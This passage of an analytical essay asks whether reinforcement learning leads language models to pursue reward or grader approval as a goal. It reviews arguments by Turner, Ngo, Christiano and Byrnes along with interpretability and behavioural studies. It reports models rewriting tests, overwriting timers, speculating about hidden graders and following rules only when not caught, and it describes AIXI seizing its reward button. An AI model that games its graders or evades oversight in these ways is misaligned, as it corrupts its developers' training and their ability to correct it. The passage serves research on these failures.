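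In response, Ngo narrowed the objection. Ngo finds it plausible that a system could come to value reward for its own sake within the current episode, and mainly doubts that this would grow into a lasting desire for reward over the long term. Ngo argues that a system's basic goals should be fairly stable, so a system that already has goals when it comes to understand reward will more easily adopt reward as a means than as an end. Similarly, if people found a radically new way to spread their genes, such as making thousands of clones of themselves, those who used it would probably do so for some other purpose.

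So the objection depends on what a system knows before its goals form. If a network begins reinforcement learning knowing nothing, it will probably learn about apples, doors and enemies before it learns about training algorithms. A language model may already know about training algorithms from the text it was pretrained on.

### Building a concept and pointing to one

In 2022 Alex Turner made a similar argument based on timing. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a system probably has to start thinking about reward early in training for reward-seeking to become its main goal. But at that stage it doesn't know what reward is. People likewise come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

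Turner no longer endorses this argument. It suited a robot that learns everything from the press of a reward button, the kind of training Turner says he was most comfortable thinking about. Language models have read about reward, reward functions and reward hacking before their reinforcement learning begins, so they can think about reward from the first episode, and training can reinforce those thoughts.

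Reward is easier to adopt as a goal if a network already has the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network needs 10,000 parameters to build a concept of what a training process is, what a score is and how one affects the other, and 50 more to point to that concept as its goal. A game-playing network that starts from nothing would need all 10,050. A language model has already built the concept because it helps to predict text, so it would need only the additional 50.

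However, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also makes other goals easier to represent. The internet contains far more discussion of good code, passing tests and satisfied customers than of policy gradients. A language model can represent any of these concepts about as easily as it can represent reward. Pretraining thus removes most of the disadvantage that Ngo described, but it doesn't give reward an advantage over other goals. To show such an advantage, one would need to argue that pursuing the other goals earns less reward in some situations.

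Representing the training signal as a goal may also take more than a general concept of reward. The concept a model learns from textbooks includes the rewards of rats and chess programs, but a reward-seeker has to aim at the reward for its own current episode. Ngo compares an agent that wants reward in general to a person who cares about genetic fitness without distinguishing their own from that of other species. A network that already represents itself and its current task might easily combine those representations with the general concept, but nobody has measured how hard this is.

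How simple a pointer is also depends on what it points to. One commenter in an online discussion with Ngo distinguished between storing a description of what earns reward in the network's parameters and working it out while the network runs. If the parameters already contain the description, a pointer to it is simple. But any fixed description will be imperfect, and a capable agent could improve on it by reasoning about its situation. For example, a coding agent might have a stored description of what reward models usually score highly, but do better by noticing that this one penalizes long functions. The goal would then have to refer to whatever the agent infers about its grader.

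The same discussion covered a shortcut that seems to favor reward-seekers. A system that wants something else, such as more computing power, might reason, "I should get high reward so that training doesn't change me," and then behave in ways that score well. Storing the original goal takes some parameters, so a simpler system might drop it and keep only "I should get high reward."

Another commenter objected that the middle step needn't be stored. A system that has the original goal and can plan will derive that step, "I should get high reward", whenever it is useful. The shortest description of the system contains the goal and the planner, and storing the middle step would only lengthen it. Removing the original goal would shorten the description, but the system would then have to store a pointer to reward, which could be as long or longer.

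This objection holds if both systems need the same planner. They may not, since a schemer also needs to reason about when to stop seeking reward. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might gradually disappear because training never uses it. The objection also applies only to goals that reward helps achieve. An agent that simply wants to write good code has no intermediate step to derive.

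Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward-seeker. But he now thinks developers could easily produce one on purpose, perhaps just by telling a language model to prioritize reward. He also worries that models learn the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward from their training text, and act it out once they see themselves as smart AIs.

Training a model on text that never mentions AI, reinforcement learning or reward hacking could help distinguish these explanations. Turner lists reward-seeking in such a model among the results that would show it comes from reinforcement learning itself and not from imitation. The experiment would also give some idea of how hard the concept is to build. If reward-seeking appeared much later in this model, or not at all, that would suggest it depends heavily on the concept supplied by pretraining. But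 the missing stereotype could also explain the result, because removing the text removes both the concept and the stereotype.

### What researchers have found inside networks

A network that has learned what reward is should have some internal trace of it. Researchers look for these traces with probes, which are simple classifiers or directions that they fit to the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about reward, but not that the network uses that information or has any goal.

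Wu and Tang provide evidence that training can change how a model uses its concepts without changing the concepts themselves. They trained two small language models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. Before training, they wrote 80 pairs of everyday, non-coding sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an automated evaluator will check one's output. The sentences in each pair differed only in the concept. For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction, which correctly classified all of the remaining 20 pairs.

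Wu and Tang then repeated the procedure on the models after reinforcement learning. The new directions were nearly identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But in the models that learned to rewrite the tests, activity along the shortcut direction rose along with the rate of cheating. Given one attempt that cheated and one that didn't, the shortcut score was higher for the cheating attempt 97% of the time. For directions representing irrelevant features such as wordiness, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance.

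These models evidently didn't need reinforcement learning to form a concept of being evaluated. But their cheating correlated more strongly and consistently with the concept of taking shortcuts than with awareness of an evaluator, and Wu and Tang suggest that the models represented what they were doing mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. This favors the view that training attaches behavior to whatever nearby concept is good enough. However, the models were small, and a direction derived from sentences about people being evaluated may not capture a model's knowledge that its own answer is about to be graded.

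Other work looks for an estimate of the score itself. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict the value of a partly finished answer,

V(s_t) = E[r(s_T) | s_t],

where s_t is the text so far and r(s_T) is 1 if the finished answer turns out to be correct and 0 otherwise. V is thus the probability that the model will get the problem right if it carries on. The probe kept its accuracy when it used less than 1% of the individual activations, which the team calls "value neurons". A separate set tracks changes in this probability as the model reasons, with peaks when it makes unexpected progress and troughs when it makes a mistake.

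Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on these neurons. They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time and gave the model mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the top value neurons in one layer hardly changed performance on questions that required only factual recall. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that simply have large activations.

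Even if the result holds up, a model can estimate its chance of success without wanting reward. In these tasks, the reward equals correctness, so the probe can't distinguish an estimate of reward from an estimate of correctness. A coding agent that only wants its program to work would also benefit from noticing that its current approach is failing. One could test which estimate the neurons represent by running the same probe on problems with faulty answer keys and checking whether the neurons follow the true answer or the rewarded one.

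Probes for cheating have a related limitation. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's activations during generation to estimate the probability that the model is reward hacking. The classifier learns from models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and from control models. It could succeed by recognizing a planned hack even if the model has no representation of reward.

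Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports the most thorough search for a concept of the grader in a leading model. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model in coding tasks from its training. Their main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into short verbal descriptions. These often mentioned a grader when the model's own text did not. Most of these descriptions only noted that a grader existed. Some suggested that the model was considering how its actions would look to the grader, and almost all of these came from tasks where a model-based grader was easy to exploit. Both kinds became more common during training, but the descriptions that only noted a grader increased more.

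The tool's descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic warns that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it. The researchers therefore checked the results with probes and found broad agreement. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but found no feature for grader awareness. They think that either the features were missing or their way of interpreting them was inadequate, probably because grader awareness is "a complex, compositional concept". Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model assembles the concept from several parts, but if it does, pointing to the concept could take more than the single label that Carlsmith's estimate assumes.

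The researchers then suppressed the grader-awareness directions while the model worked, to test for a causal effect on its behavior. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, to advertise its own good conduct, and to declare that it was following instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell, though the content of its solutions stayed much the same. So some representation of being graded helps produce behavior that earns reward, at least in how the model presents its work.

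This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal. A model could have learned a habit of sounding conscientious when someone is grading, without any expectation about what this particular grader rewards. A model with the goal would change its style if it came to believe that the grader disliked such declarations. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about its grader and measure what it then does. Relying on the model's written reasoning instead could miss this because, as OpenAI's alignment blog notes, a model can act on its beliefs about graders without stating them.

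In a simpler behavioral test, *When are concealment features learned* analyzed 2,250 responses and found that a model adjusted to stated preferences equally whether they came from reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The paper cautions that this doesn't show whether the model represents its evaluator, because the test only measures whether it follows preferences. A model trained to follow instructions might comply with everyone and still treat its real grader differently.

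Current models can easily use the concept of a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model mentioned a grader or reward in most of its long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the prompts did not mention one. The rate rose little afterward. Ordinary pretraining may not fully explain this, because the model's training data also included text generated by other models, which may have learned to mention graders or reward during their own training.

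### Where no reward is given

Most of a deployed model's conversations never enter training, so they earn no reward. Ngo thinks this makes the goal strange, because a system that wanted reward would prioritize persuading the developers, in every such conversation, to add the transcript to the training data. Developers would surely notice this behavior. Whether the system would want its transcripts added also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which is arbitrary.

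Christiano replies that training wouldn't produce such a system. Developers can only reinforce what happens in the episodes they train on. An agent that sacrifices reward to make training on an episode more likely scores lower in those episodes, so training discourages the sacrifice. He therefore expects training to produce an agent that maximizes reward on the assumption that the current episode is in training, and ignores its own influence on whether it is.

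To illustrate the difference, suppose the coding agent learns that there is a 1% chance developers will train on an honest attempt, but that they will certainly train on one that misbehaves badly. Suppose also that honest work would earn a reward of 16 and misbehavior a reward of 4.

| What the agent maximizes | Honest work | Misbehavior | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, counting untrained episodes as zero | 0.16 | 4 | Misbehavior |
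| The same, after developers subtract 20 from every reward | −0.04 | −16 | Honest work |
| Reward, assuming the episode is in training | 16 | 4 | Honest work |
| The same, after developers subtract 20 from every reward | −4 | −16 | Honest work |

Subtracting 20 from every reward makes no difference to GRPO, because every attempt's distance from the group mean stays the same. But it reverses the choice of an agent that counts untrained episodes as zero. The kind of agent Christiano describes chooses honest work either way, so its preferences fit what the algorithm reinforces. Ngo still thinks that an agent that cares about reward conditional on being trained might misbehave just enough to get its episode into the training data. Christiano answers that the update would penalize that behavior. His answer seems right for situations that come up in training, but it is less conclusive for situations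 that never do.

Even on Christiano's account, "the reward this episode would get" needs a definite meaning. It has one if developers train on a random sample of real conversations, because any conversation could have been in the sample. The meaning is much less definite in another example from the same discussion, where an AI copies itself to another server and an explosion then destroys its original lab and the machine that stored its reward. Christiano grants that the concept becomes ambiguous in such cases and that an agent might even steer toward them, but he thinks the plausible readings mostly lead to the same harmful behavior.

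Redwood Research also sees a "genuine ambiguity" about how a reward-seeker would behave in deployment. It might act as though it were in training because it can't rule that out. Developers may keep training it on the work it does in deployment, which would make that possibility real and let them correct behavior they disliked.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the version of Claude Mythos 5 it studied doesn't treat all work as if someone were grading it. The researchers found little grader awareness in coding transcripts from everyday use within the company, so the model was responding to some feature of its training tasks. When they rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the model's reward fell and it advertised its good conduct less, but its grader awareness fell only modestly, so other cues must have contributed to the difference between training and everyday use. If a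 desire for reward becomes active only when a model recognizes something like a training task, its behavior in ordinary use will depend mainly on its other motives.

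## Whether the system ever has access to its reward

A language model can learn what reward is, and even infer that someone is probably grading it, without ever receiving a reward. In standard training methods, the score goes to the procedure that adjusts the network, and the network receives only the text so far. Turner's 2022 argument against reward-seeking starts from this fact.

### Where reward enters the update

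The training procedure tries to increase the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ),

where θ is the network's parameters, τ is a possible episode, p_θ(τ) is the probability of that episode under the current policy, and R(τ) is its reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show how to find the direction in which J increases. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the direction is

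∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ)].

This is an average over episodes, in which each episode contributes its reward times the change in parameters that would make that episode more probable. Developers can estimate the average by running some episodes, without knowing how the grader scores them or how the environment works.

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, changes the parameters after an action by

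Δθ = α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s),

where s is the situation, a is the action, π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action, r is the reward, b is the baseline and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an even shorter version with no baseline.

The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. A larger reward makes the step longer, and a reward below the baseline reverses it. The policy π takes s as input, and s doesn't normally include r. The formula would work just as well if the reward came from a person the network had no way to detect.

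The multiplier is also crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that algorithms usually apply one multiplier to every token of an attempt if they don't train a second network to estimate each token's value. If the coding agent fixes a bug and also remarks that its reviewer will be pleased, a high reward makes both more likely. Over many attempts, a remark that helps the agent earn reward keeps becoming more likely, while the effect on an irrelevant remark averages out to zero because the remark appears in bad attempts as often as in good ones.

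### One action taken for two reasons

An example with invented numbers shows what a single update does. Suppose the coding agent is deciding whether to add a check for empty input. Two thoughts can push it toward adding the check: that the user needs it, and that the grader will test for it. Let U and G equal 1 when the corresponding thought occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and let the probability of adding the check be

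p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_U U + w_G G)),

where the weights w_U and w_G both start at 1. With neither thought, the agent adds the check half the time. With one of them, it does so 73% of the time.

The agent adds the check and gets a reward of 16, which is 4 above the baseline of 12. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of a thought that occurred alone rises by 0.1 × 4 × (1 − 0.73), or about 0.11. The weight of a thought that didn't occur has a gradient of zero, so it stays at 1.

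| Thought behind the action | New weight on "the user needs it" | New weight on "the grader will test for it" |
|---|---|---|
| The user needs it | 1.11 | 1 |
| The grader will test for it | 1 | 1.11 |
| Both | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Every row has the same action and reward, but the updates produce different agents. In a language model, the updates also affect the written reasoning, since it consists of tokens too. If the agent wrote "the grader will test for it" before adding the check, the update makes that sentence more likely to recur and gives it more influence.

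The example is slightly oversimplified. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew the wording in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. To see an exception, suppose that the strength of the thought G in this example depends on an adjustable parameter that is currently zero. A slightly stronger G would have made the check more likely, so the gradient raises that parameter too, even though the agent was thinking only about the user. This can happen only if the network already connects thoughts about the grader with adding checks, but language models are trained on enough text about testing that many such connections probably exist before reinforcement learning starts.

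### Turner's argument from credit assignment

Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner illustrates it with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. On the way, the person thinks that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see everyone. The taste of the pizza triggers a reward in the brain. The reward makes thoughts like these more likely to guide the person in similar situations, but nothing in this process creates a thought about reward.

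A different person might think, "This pizza is going to be so rewarding." The same reward would then strengthen that thought, and the person would become a little more of a reward-seeker. So Turner accepts that reinforcement can produce reward-seeking, but sees it as one of many possible results. It happens most directly when an agent already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

Turner imagines a robot that earns reward for putting away trash in a blue room. Nobody expects it to think, "If I put the trash away, the wall will be blue," and come to value blue walls. Turner sees no better reason to expect it to think about reward early in training.

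The blue-walls comparison is a good reply to anyone who assumes that reinforcement learning automatically produces thoughts about reward, but it is weaker for a language model with a fallible grader. Thinking about blue walls never helps the robot put away trash, whereas thinking about the grader can help a coding agent notice that a test passes only if the answer is wrong. Turner has also dropped the claim that thoughts about reward would come too late, because language models know about reward from the start.

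### Refusing to explore

The second part of Turner's argument is that an agent that does understand reward may, like the agents Byrnes describes, avoid experiences that would change what it wants. If a person trains the trash robot by pressing a button, and the robot cares about putting away trash, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because that would strengthen its tendency to press buttons instead of putting away trash. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might have.

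This protection only works if the robot understands what the button does before first pressing it. A robot that presses the button by accident early in training will learn to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands it.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, doubts that the agent would hold back. He argues that training in a complicated environment should reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which would lead the agent to try manipulating people too. Turner replies that the habit would become more selective as the agent learned that some experiments change its values for the worse. Turner himself, for example, is curious about math and art but not about trying a life of crime. He considers this outcome plausible but isn't very confident that it carries over to AI.

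An agent that understands training might instead seek the reward to protect its goal, reasoning that training will change the goal little if the attempt scores highly. This plan is coherent because of credit assignment: the update would strengthen the whole line of reasoning that led to the reward, including the goal it serves. Avoiding the reward makes sense only if the agent expects the update to strengthen a desire for reward instead.

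Refusal is also easier when the temptation is a single act that the agent could recognize, such as pressing a button or editing its own score. Pleasing a reward model isn't a single act. A language model's outputs vary because the software draws each token at random, so some will suit the grader slightly better than others even if the agent never decides to experiment. The agent would have much more trouble refusing to ever phrase a summary in the way that reviewers happen to like.

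### Agents that consult reward when they choose

Turner limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE, in which reward changes the policy after the agent acts. In other designs, the agent uses reward, or an estimate of it, to choose its actions. In value iteration, for example, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate in its table, so if it explores fully, it goes wherever the reward is highest.

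The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action a at step k:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

At each step, the agent receives an observation o and a reward r. It considers every program q that could be producing what it receives and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to the final step m.

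AIXI perceives its reward and chooses actions to maximize it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if AIXI's programmers rewarded it by pressing a button, it would use its intelligence to take control of the button. Turner agrees but considers this irrelevant in practice, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition and he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

AIXI also contains a simplicity prior, but that prior ranks explanations of the world, not goals. AIXI's goal is written into its rule, so it never competes with simpler or more complicated ones. AIXI shows what a capable reward-maximizer would do, but it provides no evidence that training would produce one.

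A small change in design removes the motive to seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that uses its present scoring rule to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan. The philosopher Daniel Dewey calls this agent an observation-utility maximizer. Suppose the rule gives points for clean rooms. The agent would reject a plan to rewrite the rule to give a million points for nothing, because the plan leads to a dirty room, which the present rule scores badly. An agent that maximizes the future output of its scoring rule would adopt the plan. The two agents might use the same rule and behave identically until one of them has a chance to change it.

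Practical systems lie between REINFORCE and AIXI. Some learn a model that predicts reward and search for plans with high predicted reward. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Turner's essay, notes that such an agent acts much more like a maximizer than one that is merely adjusted by reward, and Jacob Cannell is willing to bet on it. In an example from the discussion, an agent has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then encounters a maze with a blueberry worth 100. Turner thinks that a reflective agent might avoid the blueberry to keep its interest in raspberries. Cannell expects EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that plans with a learned model, to go for the blueberry.

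Cannell is probably right about that algorithm, since it has no separate goal of getting raspberries to protect. But such a planner maximizes predicted reward, and the predictions come from past episodes. If good code and high reward always went together in those episodes, the reward model may have learned to predict reward from the quality of the code. It would then give a low score to a plan that overwrites the reward number and leaves the code broken, and the planner would reject that plan even though it would have earned a high reward. The question of which goal is the simplest fit therefore also applies to the reward model.

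### What changes when reward becomes an input

Developers can also feed the reward into a network they train with REINFORCE. Suppose a network chooses between two slot machines, of which only the left one pays. If it receives no input, it learns to choose left, and it will keep choosing left if the developers stop training and swap the machines. Now suppose the network has a memory and sees the result of each pull, and the developers often swap the machines during training. It can learn to switch after a few pulls without a payout. Once it has learned this, it will keep doing so with its parameters frozen.

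REINFORCE trained both networks, but only the second responds to the rewards it is currently getting. A simple training algorithm can therefore produce a network that does its own learning from reward, so Turner's restriction to policy gradient methods doesn't rule out reward-sensitive behavior. It is less clear whether the second network has reward as its goal. The network has never had to choose between a payout and anything else, so it may be using the payout only as evidence about which machine works.

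Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Turner's essay, describes how an agent might come to want such a number. The agent receives its reward as an input, and a curious agent would notice that the number depends on its own behavior. It might then consider whether to try to increase the number. If it decides not to, Dai argues, a slight change that made it decide to try would raise its expected reward, so training should push it toward trying.

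Quintin Pope replies that the algorithm can reinforce the answer yes only after the agent has tried acting on it. Matthew Gray, another commenter, finds this a fragile protection, since the agent may be hooked the first time it tries. The update formula supports Pope on the need for a first attempt, apart from indirect effects like the one on the thought G above. It also supports Gray, because the policy gives most actions some small probability, and one success is enough to start the strengthening.

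### Inferring the grader from the prompt

Language models usually don't receive their reward as an input, but they often receive clues about it. The coding agent may be able to run some of the tests before submitting its code and so learn part of its grade in advance. It can't see the reward model's rating, but it can guess what a reviewer would like.

The network's parameters contain traces of past rewards. Each update makes well-rewarded behavior more likely, so after many updates the parameters can reflect a great deal about what graders tend to like, even though the network never received a score as input. These traces may be no more than habits, but if the network can also use them to predict what a particular grader will like, it has the information a reward-seeker needs.

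In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a research summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It was responding to a description of what would be rewarded, without seeing any reward.

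Models also make such inferences from much less evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the written reasoning of models from the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. On an impossible coding task, a model speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. In a scenario about falsifying logs, it considered whether the scoring used a language model to judge how believable its answer was or only checked for keywords. Such reasoning became more common during reinforcement learning, and models increasingly searched their environment for a grader they assumed existed.

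Models sometimes guess wrong about what is rewarded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognize a test of its alignment and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. During training, a wrong guess tends to lower the reward, so the update weakens the reasoning behind it. Updates strengthen the reasoning behind good guesses, and they also strengthen the general habit of guessing as long as it raises the reward on average.

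This removes the strongest form of the objection that a system can't pursue something it never perceives. People pursue many things they can't perceive at the time, such as a good grade on an exam that nobody has marked yet. To pursue that grade, they need some idea of what the examiner is looking for.

### Early correlations and small gaps

It is still unclear whether reasoning about the grader, once it occurs, will displace other motives. Byrnes argues that early correlations may lock in either goal, which suggests that such reasoning need not displace them. Christiano and Finnveden reply that even small, constant gaps between reward and task favor thinking about reward, which suggests that it will.

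The policy-gradient formula can show how strong this pressure is. Suppose that the agent reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts and about the task in the rest, that one adjustable number (the log-odds of p) sets this share, and that reasoning about the grader earns Δ more reward on average. REINFORCE then changes that number by an average of

α p (1 − p) Δ

per attempt. The table shows roughly how many attempts it takes for reasoning about the grader to reach 90%, with a learning rate of 0.1.

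| Starting share | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.01 points | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 27,000 | No average change |
| 1% | 1,200 | 120,000 | No average change |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 million | No average change |
| 0% | Never | Never | Never |

Christiano and Finnveden are right about the direction of the change. In this model, any gap favors reasoning about the grader for as long as training continues, provided that the agent does it at least occasionally. But the starting share matters a great deal, because the agent must reason about the grader before training can reinforce it. A gap of 0.01 points means that the agent loses an average of one point per hundred episodes. With a gap that small, an agent that rarely reasons about its grader could finish training with its original motives largely intact. Real networks generalize from one task to another, which could speed up the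 change, but noise in the rewards could outweigh such a small gap.

Pretraining therefore both supplies the concept of a grader and raises the starting share. Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader or reward in most of its long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, which puts it far from the bottom rows of the table.

Byrnes has since made a more pessimistic argument about a related motive in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). Byrnes points out that developers can't catch every violation of their rules, so their rewards reinforce "follow the rules" inconsistently but reinforce "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" consistently. Byrnes expects systems to end up with the second motive. The argument is about future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, and Byrnes doesn't think that was true of language models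 in 2025.

Byrnes argues that a simplicity prior would not prevent this, even though the second motive is longer. He says such a prior can break ties only when there is no evidence either way, and here the agent has seen for itself that undetected violations are rewarded. Reinforcement learning already handles such exceptions. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

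Byrnes also doesn't expect punishment to remove the motive. A prisoner who is caught escaping several times still wants to be free, and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open and unguarded. Similarly, an agent that falls for a trap may only learn more about what its developers can detect. This is a risk for any agent that already predicts its grader, because training can correct the prediction without changing the goal. But an agent that follows the rules for some other reason, and rarely considers breaking them, gets few of the experiences that Byrnes's argument requires.

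### Perceiving the number and predicting the grader

The argument that reward-seeking is the simplest goal doesn't require the agent to perceive its reward. The agent must be able to use its prompt and knowledge to predict what the grader will favor, and it must sometimes act on those predictions during training. Acting on them must also earn more reward than ignoring the grader. Current language models often meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on how good the grader is.

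But these conditions only support a goal such as pleasing the grader. In a discussion of *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter suggests asking which link in the causal chain leading to the reward a system aims at. The example was a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. The commenter places the timer early in the chain, as an input to the reward function, like a camera. A model can tamper with such an input because it wants a good measured result on the task, without caring about the reward that is eventually computed from it.

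The coding agent can read test results and guess at a reviewer's taste, and its rewards depend on how well it does both. As long as it has no access to the final reward number, a desire for that number would have to come from somewhere else, such as how the network generalizes or what it has read about AI systems that want reward.

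## When proxies and narrow habits are cheaper than the signal

An agent that tries to please its grader can use the same goal in every training task, as long as it can work out what each grader favors. A patchwork of narrower motives can earn the same reward without any such reasoning. Which of the two training produces depends a lot on how varied the training environments are. (An environment is a kind of task together with the grader that scores it.)

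### One motive for each kind of grader

Suppose developers train the coding agent on 10,000 tasks but use only three kinds of grader: tests, the reward model, and a timer that rewards fast programs. The agent can then cover every task with three motives. It tries to pass the tests when it sees a test file, writes in the style the reward model scores highly when it has to explain its work, and cuts the running time when the request mentions speed. If each motive also fits its grader's mistakes, the agent earns full reward on all 10,000 tasks without thinking about reward. As with the exceptions to a single proxy, the length of this solution depends on the number of kinds of grader and hardly at all on the number of tasks.

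Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, considers such a patchwork highly plausible because developers may only ever use a few reward functions. Each motive has to correlate with reward only where it is active, which is much easier than correlating with reward everywhere. Many more motives therefore qualify, including some that hardly count as goals, such as a habit of closing every bracket. Some motives also rarely affect behavior. For example, an agent might always care about passing faulty tests but act on this only when a test is faulty.

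A patchwork needs some way to select the right motive. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a network tends to develop separate policies with a simple switch between them when its environments are easy to tell apart and skills learned in one are of little use in another. If the skills carry over, a single mechanism can work in all of them. If the environments conflict and look alike, each phase of training partly overwrites the last. One commenter objected that a switch is useless if developers finish training on one environment before starting the next, because the right policy never changes within a phase. A switch helps only if the environments overlap or alternate. The example with three graders meets these conditions if the developers mix the tasks, since a test file or a mention of speed is an obvious cue.

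Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions using one of two conditional policies, "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly if the question is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model initially answered as each about half the time. After reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, it answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero.

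The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected a policy that refused to. This shows that training can select between whole policies based on how they perform in one set of situations, and that the selected policy also determines the model's behavior in other situations. The team built the two policies by hand, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a patchwork.

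### The speed of narrow habits

Narrow habits also take less computation. Suppose that thinking about the grader adds 500 tokens to every episode and that the developers subtract 0.001 points per token to keep answers short. The thinking then lowers the score by 0.5 points per episode. If it gains one point in 1% of episodes, it adds only 0.01 points on average, so training favors the agent that skips it. Training would favor the thinking only if it gained that point in more than half of the episodes.

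Speed can matter even when training doesn't penalize slowness. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do before it writes the next token. A habit that links a cue to an action may fit within those layers, while working out from the task what the grader will probably check, and then what code would be best, may require written reasoning.

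Mallen points out that a reward-seeker can use habits too. It could handle familiar tasks by habit and think about the grader only when something looks unusual, which would make it nearly as fast as a patchwork. But it would have to recognize when to override a habit. Training would also have fewer chances to strengthen its reward-seeking, because an episode completed by habit mainly strengthens the habit.

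### Why new environments favor a general motive

Mallen doubts that training will produce a very fragmented patchwork, mainly because a patchwork performs badly in environments for which it has no motive yet. Suppose the developers add a task in which the agent designs a database, and a program checks for features that the request doesn't mention. None of the three motives helps. If the agent can still work out what the checker looks for and acts on that, it earns more reward, and the update strengthens its tendency to work out what graders look for. Every new kind of environment can strengthen that tendency further.

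Mallen compares this to how language models learn from text. Training on a passage makes a model slightly better at predicting that passage and at using general patterns that help with many passages. Nearly every passage strengthens the general patterns, so they make up much of what the model learns.

The argument works only for environments that are new in a relevant way. A thousand more tasks with the same kind of tests give a general motive no advantage over "pass the tests". The general motive also doesn't have to be about reward. An agent that tries to work out what the user needs might guess the missing database features as well as one that seeks reward, and it would lose reward only where the checker requires something the user doesn't want.

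### A mathematical model of the competition

*Physics of RL* puts this competition into equations. Let p be the probability that the agent reasons about how to get a high reward in a given attempt, s its success rate when it does, and l its success rate when it doesn't. The essay calls l the "local skill" because it comes from habits that may work in only one environment. The expected reward in one environment is

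R = p·s + (1 − p)·l.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the model writes each one as a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), of a number that training can adjust freely: p = σ(a), s = σ(b) and l = σ(c). The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which gives the gradients

∂R/∂a = p(1 − p)(s − l),

∂R/∂b = p·s(1 − s),

∂R/∂c = (1 − p)·l(1 − l).

The gradient for a has the same form as the earlier formula for a fixed gap between reasoning about the grader and reasoning about the task, but here the gap s − l can close. The other two gradients show that each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it. In the full model, each quantity has its own learning speed, or "learnability", which this example sets to 1.

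Suppose p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and l = 0.5, so the agent rarely reasons about reward, but doing so helps at first. The table shows how strongly training pushes on each quantity with one environment and with 1,000. In the second case, reasoning about reward and skill at it carry over fully between environments, while local skill doesn't carry over at all.

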